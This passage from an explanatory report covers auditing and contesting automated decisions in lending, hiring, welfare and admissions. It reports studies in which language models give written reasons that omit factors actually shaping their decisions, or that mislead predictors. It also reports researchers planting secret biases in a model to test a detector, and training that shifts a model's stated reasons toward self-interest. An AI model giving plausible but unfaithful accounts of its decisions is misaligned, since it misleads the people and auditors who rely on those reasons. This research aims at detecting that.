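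*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) also found systematic mismatches between reasons and behaviour in three leading commercial models on medical tasks.

#### Finance and hiring

Pawar and colleagues asked eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models to match 100 invented clients with financial advisers and name the three most influential of 18 facts about each client. In 57.6 per cent of responses, at least one unnamed fact had a higher necessity score than the lowest-scoring named fact. This is a demanding test because it compares the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed facts with the lowest-scoring of three named ones, and each score is based on only three queries. The stated order was also only loosely related to measured necessity, with an average rank correlation of 0.35.

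*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for influences that models leave out of their written reasoning. A language model suggests factors that might matter, and for each factor, software creates pairs of applications that differ in it. A factor counts as an unmentioned influence if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning mentions it in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs with different decisions.

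A test of seven models from 2025 found that, in hiring, five favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people, usually without citing these factors. The shifts were about 3 to 5 percentage points. In lending, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one applicant and acceptable for the other. Both explanations drew on the application and supported the decision, so only comparing them revealed the influence of religion.

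When the researchers planted secret biases in a model, the method found 85 per cent of them. It can only find factors that someone suggests, and its edits may change more than the intended factor.

#### Mortgages

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the postcode comparison in the running example. They gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. The applicant's finances were the same in both versions, but one described a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level.

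Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The fourth, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions, but when it refused both, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority neighbourhood in 12 of 15 comparisons. The finances were identical, so they cannot explain the extra reasons. The differences were small. Llama-3.1-8B's largest was an average of 2.46 reasons against 2.27. Still, an applicant who receives an extra reason may waste effort on a problem that did not affect the decision.

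Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably reduce the disparities and sometimes increased them. An auditor should therefore compare the reasons the model gives in matched pairs, even when the decisions agree.

#### Evidence that reasons are informative

A reason can omit an influence and still help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models predict another model's answer to a case that differed from an earlier one in at most two features. The predictors always saw the earlier answer, and saw its explanation only half the time. If a₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and a₁ their accuracy with it, the gain is

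(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

The gain is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that the explanations close, so a rise from 70 to 79 per cent is a gain of 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment and other subjects, the gain was between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer.

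However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. An auditor can use written reasons to decide what to test first. But an applicant has only one decision to contest, and the reason she is given may be wrong even if such reasons are usually informative.

### Training, instructions and the reasons a model gives

A company can change the reasons a model gives for the same cases by training it further. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained three models further on examples that either followed or broke social norms of fairness. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to expose favouritism in an appointment, and two people classified a sample of the models' reasons.

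Before training on norm-breaking examples, about 40 per cent of LLaMA-3.2-11B's reasons appealed to rules or professional limits, and another 40 per cent to moral principles. After the training, 85 per cent appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. Instructions at the start of the conversation could override the training. With instructions to be honest and fair, all the reasons from every version of LLaMA appealed to moral principles. With the opposite instructions, 85 per cent of the original model's reasons appealed to self-interest.

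Each of these percentages is based on only 20 responses. The other two models also shifted, but Qwen-3.5-9B still gave mostly moral reasons after the norm-breaking training, and Pixtral-12B often wrote incoherent reasons. The norm-breaking examples were also longer and used a more varied vocabulary, so their style may explain part of the effect.

Norm-breaking training also made the models state their positions more explicitly and consistently. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a coherent defence of a harmful decision is harder to contest than a confused one. They propose keeping written reasons as a kind of testimony, even if the model wrote them after making the decision. An auditor who does this should also record the model's version and instructions, because a new instruction could change the reasons after the audit.

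### VERDICT

An applicant might ask a language model what would reverse its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to suggest changes so large that they reveal little, and that their answers can be misleading. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* introduces VERDICT, a system for clinical trials that instead finds what would reverse a decision by using a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true.

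Suppose a trial requires stage IV cancer and adequate kidney function. The patient has stage III cancer, and her record contains no kidney test. VERDICT works as follows:

1. A language model turns the trial's requirements into separate logical conditions.
2. It reads the patient's record and marks each condition as observed, filled in under a stated policy for missing data, or unresolved. Here it records stage III as observed and leaves kidney function unresolved.
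3. The solver checks whether the patient can meet all the conditions. She cannot, because of the cancer stage, so she is ineligible.
4. The solver finds the smallest set of recorded facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. It returns the cancer stage, and lists adequate kidney function as an assumption.
5. A language model puts the result into plain words.

If the patient also took a forbidden medicine, the solver would list both obstacles, so she would learn about them at the same time. The decision and its reasons come from the same calculation, and the same recorded facts always produce the same result. By contrast, when the researchers gave ordinary language-model systems an explicit policy for missing data, the systems' decisions agreed with it at most 81 per cent of the time.

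VERDICT was also more accurate than competing systems. Using GPT-5-mini, it matched the official judgment for 304 of 363 patient-trial pairs. Of the 59 disagreements, 31 came from how it handled missing information and 10 from misreading the text. In blind comparisons, a clinician preferred its explanations to those of two other systems in 24 of 32 cases, although one clinician's view is limited evidence.

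Changing the listed conditions is guaranteed to reverse the decision only in the logical version of the case. If the language model overlooks a test result or misstates a requirement, the solver derives the wrong decision even though its logic is correct. The written summary could also misdescribe the solver's result. The patient records in both benchmarks were synthetic, and real hospital notes are often longer and more contradictory.

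In a CV-screening system built this way, the language model could still discriminate when it reads the CV. For example, it might count the shop manager's staff payroll work as relevant experience for a man but not for a woman. An auditor could find where the difference arose by submitting a matched pair of CVs and comparing the recorded values as well as the decisions.

The design also needs requirements that someone can write down. A clinical trial has them, but a bank that estimates the risk of default from past borrowers may not. A solver could apply the bank's threshold consistently and still rely on a score that penalises applicants for their postcode.

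## Using audit findings to contest and correct decisions

When a bank refuses an applicant, an audit finding helps that applicant only if someone with power over the bank accepts it. The bank may dispute the test, or it may correct its model for future customers without reversing past refusals.

### What the audit report has to record

Other people must be able to repeat the audit, including an expert the bank hires to attack it. The report therefore needs to include every application the auditor sent, every answer and its date, the code and random seeds that generated the applications, and the standard set before testing. It should also include the tests that found nothing, because one reversed decision in 60 pairs means something different from one in 6,000.

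A reviewer also needs records that only the bank holds. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) lists the inputs the system received, the version of the model that ran, and the relevant facts about the world at the time. For the bank, those facts include which postcodes counted as mostly minority. If a new census changes the applicant's postcode from P = 1 to P = 0, the same application will now get a loan, and the bank could deny that her address ever mattered. Aler Tubella and colleagues accept that such thorough records can conflict with data protection. Where records are missing, they suggest rerunning the decision under observation, which can still catch some violations.

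The bank cannot escape responsibility by blaming its software. Aler Tubella and colleagues describe how Lufthansa's automated pricing raised fares by up to 30 per cent after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa first told Germany's competition authority that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The authority replied that this made no difference, but cleared the airline because the cheaper seats were almost sold out and prices within each fare class were comparable to those of earlier years. If a credit agency's score decided the case, the agency may share responsibility with the bank, as the *SCHUFA* ruling shows.

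### Errors that a counterfactual can reveal

Huang and Grote examine three grounds for contesting a decision and ask whether a counterfactual explanation would reveal each one to the person affected.

Their example of discrimination is Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his lawsuit argued that the tests were irrelevant to the work and screened out people with certain mental health conditions. He has no case unless a better test result would have got him an interview, but he must also show that his illness lowered the result and had too little bearing on the job. A counterfactual that changes only a candidate's race might be enough on its own. The loan applicant's position is closer to Behm's, since she would have to connect her postcode with ethnicity.

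Huang and Grote argue that a person may rely on any counterfactual that changes only a forbidden feature, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. They require the decision's dependence on that feature to be robust enough to justify a review. The bank therefore could not dismiss the applicant's complaint by pointing out that €1,034 more a month would have been enough.

Choosing the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a woman from a minority, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, an auditor has to test the features together as well as separately. With k suspect features and one alternative value for each, there are 2^k − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

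A decision can also be wrong because a generally sound pattern doesn't fit the person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, with the counterfactual that his risk would be lower if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain little iron. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can learn from the counterfactual which pattern the model applied, but he needs medical knowledge to see why it fails for him. The loan applicant might have missed a payment only because she was in hospital. Learning that the missed payment counted against her would help only if she realised that the hospital stay could matter.

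Counterfactuals are least useful for errors in the data. Suppose the bank's file wrongly gives the applicant two defaults instead of one. Her z is then 1.52, and the bank could truthfully write that she would have got the loan with an income of about €5,334, but that letter would not reveal the mistake. The error would also hide the discrimination, because changing the postcode in the faulty file lowers z only to 0.82, and the bank still refuses. Huang and Grote recommend the simpler solution of showing people their records and asking them to confirm that they are correct.

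*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) similarly concludes, for a wider range of methods, that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors are all of limited value for contesting decisions. The section on explaining a single decision showed that all three can fail the refused applicant. The paper attributes the neglect of contestability partly to the lack of a formal definition.

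These failures come largely from letting software select the information she receives. If she chose the question herself, she could get a counterfactual about the postcode, which would be very good evidence.

### Letting applicants send their own queries

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changed inputs on the model used to decide their case. Each person could then check her own suspicions, and the institution would have less chance to choose a convenient explanation.

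Suppose the bank gives the applicant four queries and returns only decisions. After checking her file, she could use them as follows:

| Query | Change to her application | Answer | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Refused | The model still gives the original decision |
| 2 | Postcode with P = 0 | Loan | Her refusal depended on the postcode |
| 3 | Income of €3,300 | Refused | A raise of €500 would not have been enough |
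| 4 | Income of €3,300 and postcode with P = 0 | Loan | The postcode also matters at a higher income |

The second answer gives her grounds for a review, and the last two show that the effect also occurs at other incomes. With the mix of applicants assumed earlier, the bank refuses about 36 per cent of applicants. One query about the postcode would reverse the decision for about one in six refused applicants, and for half of those refused in P = 1 postcodes.

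Most people would not know what to ask. Behm knew his diagnosis but may not have realised it was relevant to a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that institutions publish which features matter most in the model, and that people get help from case workers who know the law, the subject and earlier disputes. A case worker who had seen several refusals from the same streets would test the postcode first.

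Queries are limited because too many answers could expose other people's data or the bank's model. But customers could get around a per-person limit by pooling their queries. Finding the two income thresholds earlier took 20 queries, which five customers could make with four each. Huang and Grote also warn that people who understand a model can manipulate the information they give, and that privileged people are better able to do so. An applicant who learned about the postcode rule might give a relative's address.

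They do not specify how much cost is acceptable. Sceptics about the right to explanation prefer to have independent bodies test models, which costs less per person and requires no knowledge from applicants. But such a body might approve a model without examining a particular applicant's refusal. Explanations and independent testing work better together, because an auditor can estimate how many people a fault affects and an applicant can show that she is one of them.

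### From a complaint to a review

An applicant with good evidence still needs a procedure for presenting it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that an explanation may help someone decide whether to complain but be insufficient for the review, and that a counterfactual is unlikely to be enough in court.

Henin and Le Métayer set out a framework for such disputes in *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions*, published in 2021, and built a trial version for credit decisions. Their central requirement is that anyone who calls a decision good must refer to a norm that is independent of the system, and must provide evidence that the norm applies to the case. For the refused applicant, a procedure based on that requirement could run like this:

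1. She identifies the decision and says which result she thinks is right.
2. She states a norm, such as "people with the same income and defaults get the same decision wherever they live".
3. She shows that it applies, using her file and the answers to her queries.
4. The bank accepts the challenge or replies with a norm and evidence of its own.
5. A reviewer checks the evidence and decides which norm takes priority.

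At the fourth step, the bank cannot rely only on the model's estimate that she has a 65 per cent chance of default, because she is disputing that estimate. It could cite a policy of refusing people who are more likely than not to default, and support it with repayment records for people like her. Even then, the reviewer might decide that a ban on discrimination overrides the policy. A statistical reason for the refusal should not satisfy the reviewer alone, since Zhou and Joachims showed that a decision-maker can find one for almost any decision.

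Aler Tubella and colleagues propose setting the norms for a system before anyone contests its decisions. Lawyers and developers first collect the laws that apply to the system and turn them into conditions that a program can check. For an airline, one condition might be that the price of a fare class must stay within 30 per cent of its average on the same route and date over the previous five years. Staff, and ideally users and regulators, then review the conditions. The result is a "compliance contract", and contesting a decision means asking whether the system complied with the contract in that case. Checking only contested decisions takes fewer resources than checking all of them.

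This makes reviews faster and more predictable, but much depends on who writes the contract. If the bank's contract only bars ethnicity as an input, the applicant's refusal passes review. Aler Tubella and colleagues want regulators to approve the conditions, and suggest that a company should then be able to dismiss a complaint by proving that it met them. That would be unfair to someone whose complaint is that the conditions omit her problem. An applicant should therefore be able to propose a missing norm, as Henin and Le Métayer's approach allows.

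### A new decision, a changed model or withdrawal

Suppose the reviewer agrees that the bank may not use the postcode. The reviewer could order a new decision for the applicant, a change to the model, or an end to its use. An order to "remove the postcode" is ambiguous, because the bank could treat everyone as if P were 0, or it could fit the formula again without a postcode term. Refitting would give roughly the same formula as the earlier surrogate without the postcode. These are the consequences for people with one default:

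| Rule | Income needed with P = 1 | Income needed with P = 0 | Applicant on €2,800 | Someone like her colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | €3,833 | €2,667 | Refused | Loan |
| P set to 0 for everyone | €2,667 | €2,667 | Loan | Loan |
| Formula refitted without postcode | €2,900 | €2,900 | Refused | Refused |

Both changes end the unequal treatment, but the applicant gets her loan only if the bank sets P to 0 for everyone. If the bank refits the formula instead, she will win her case but still be refused, and so will future applicants like her colleague. The bank has a reason to prefer refitting, because setting P to 0 lowers its estimates of risk without any evidence that borrowers have become safer. A reviewer therefore has to state whether the applicant is entitled to the decision her colleague received, or only to a decision under a lawful rule.

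The reviewer should also consider people who never complained. Of every 10,000 past applicants, the bank would have refused about 600 because of their postcode. It can find them by rerunning the old applications with P = 0, if it kept the records and the old model.

Withdrawing the model gives the decision back to loan officers, who may be slower and have biases of their own. Withdrawal makes most sense when the fault affects so much of the system that correcting one input would not help.

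### South Africa's automated grant checks

In January 2025, South Africa's High Court chose something close to withdrawal in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The case concerned the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month to adults with little or no income. The state's system compares each applicant with government databases and checks with the applicant's bank how much money came in that month. It refuses the grant if the total is above R624. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these checks and other rules.

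Nobody disputed that the bank check counted all deposits, so the claimants did not have to send queries to discover the rule. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit could be a short-term loan or money meant for somebody else. If an otherwise eligible person with no income received R700 to pass on to a relative, the check would disqualify her. Judge Twala held that "income" in the regulations meant money received regularly from work, business or investments, so the check was wrong to count every deposit as income.

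Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. People remained listed in tax, student aid and unemployment insurance records after they had stopped being active there. The claimants cited a 2021 research report that estimated the system wrongly rejected 35 per cent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers inferred that figure from the age of the data and how often people change jobs, so it is less certain than a count of checked cases. But grant applicants also gave sworn statements describing individual errors, and the government did not contradict them.

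The National Treasury argued that no other method could prove income as reliably, and that people could appeal mistakes. But the regulations barred new evidence on appeal, so someone the system had refused because of R700 could not submit proof that the money belonged to a relative. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

The claimants had proposed a milder remedy for the bank check. The grants agency would have had to report within six months on how it would correct the faults, and ignore the check's results until the court was satisfied. Twala instead declared invalid the regulations behind both the bank and database checks, the ban on new evidence, and the rule that people could apply only online. He allowed the agency to keep asking applicants about their income. He did not order it to reopen past refusals.

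The government appealed. GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* reports that Twala himself gave permission because the case was so complex and serious. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal normally suspends such orders in South Africa, so people refused by the checks have yet to benefit from the ruling. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that the Treasury told the appeal court that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year.

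According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), the claimants told the appeal judges that the databases had an error rate of 33 per cent and that the agency rejected 99 per cent of appeals. The high rejection rate is weak evidence here that the first decisions were nearly all correct, because an appeal that considers only the original information tends to repeat the original mistake.

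### Audits of hiring, welfare and university admissions

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires audits even if no one has complained. An employer that screens candidates with certain automated tools must have an independent auditor test the tool each year and must publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to change a tool with poor results. The ratio can also miss unequal treatment. For example, the 200 loan applications used earlier would get a perfect ratio of 1 because both groups had the same refusal rate.

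For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing report does not prove a breach. New York State's Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in about two years, and candidates who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

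Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the model and its training data, which let them vary the characteristics of typical recipients and see how the scores changed. The model used 315 inputs, and being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The reporters' audit, published in 2023, explained the harm more fully, but Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021 after outside criticism.

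Amsterdam tried to avoid the same faults with a system called Smart Check. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2025) draws on the unusually wide access the city gave reporters. The city chose a readable additive model with 15 inputs and left out nationality, gender and postcode. Tests still showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers reduced the gap by reweighting the training cases. When the city tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. An auditor who had tested the model only before this trial would have approved it. The model also did no better than the existing process at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

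Publishing an algorithm can leave the important part of a decision hidden, as happened with university admissions in France. Tajouri and colleagues use this case to examine when an explanation helps to justify a decision. The state publishes the code of Parcoursup, the national platform that matches applicants with places. But universities rank the applicants, sometimes with their own calculations, which they did not have to publish. In April 2020, France's Constitutional Council ruled that each institution must publish its criteria after the admissions round and say how far it used an algorithm. A rejected applicant can then compare her result with the criteria, though they may not show how much each one counted in her case.

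### Rudin's case for readable models

Much of this effort would be unnecessary if institutions used models that people could read. In an influential 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that they should do so for all high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person affected cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

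Rudin rejects the common assumption that readable models are less accurate. Where the data consist of meaningful features, such as income and defaults, she argues that careful preparation usually makes the difference small. Her best-known example concerns the same Florida records as the COMPAS audits. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these conditions holds:

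- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS on those records. A defendant can check every fact they rely on and object to the use of age or sex. Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate a readable model is on the same task.

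The strongest reply is that accuracy also matters to applicants. If a more complex model correctly decided one more case in every hundred, a bank with 100,000 applicants would make 1,000 fewer mistakes. Some of those mistakes would be refusals of people who would have repaid, and it is hard to justify to them that they were refused so that others could read the formula. Readability also does not ensure that people notice errors. In experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at spotting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to consider.

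How well a readable model compares with more complex ones on accuracy seems to depend on the type of readable model. Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets in 2015 and found that several predicted default significantly better than logistic regression, the type of model in the running example. But additive models with curves can capture patterns that logistic regression misses. Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 datasets in 2025 and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for data in tables. Complex networks have a much clearer advantage on images and free text, because a single pixel or word means little by itself.

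A lender should have to show on its own data that a black box is more accurate than a good, readable additive model, and by how much. Many lenders could probably use the additive model with little loss of accuracy. If the difference is large, a regulator can weigh the mistakes the black box avoids against the greater difficulty of finding and contesting the ones it still makes.

A readable model helps outsiders only if they are allowed to read it. The bank's formula has three weights, and anyone who saw it would quickly notice the 0.7 for postcode. The applicant faces a black box because the bank keeps the formula secret, so replacing the model would not help her unless the bank also had to disclose the new one. A disclosed model would still need testing, as Amsterdam discovered with a model its own staff could read.
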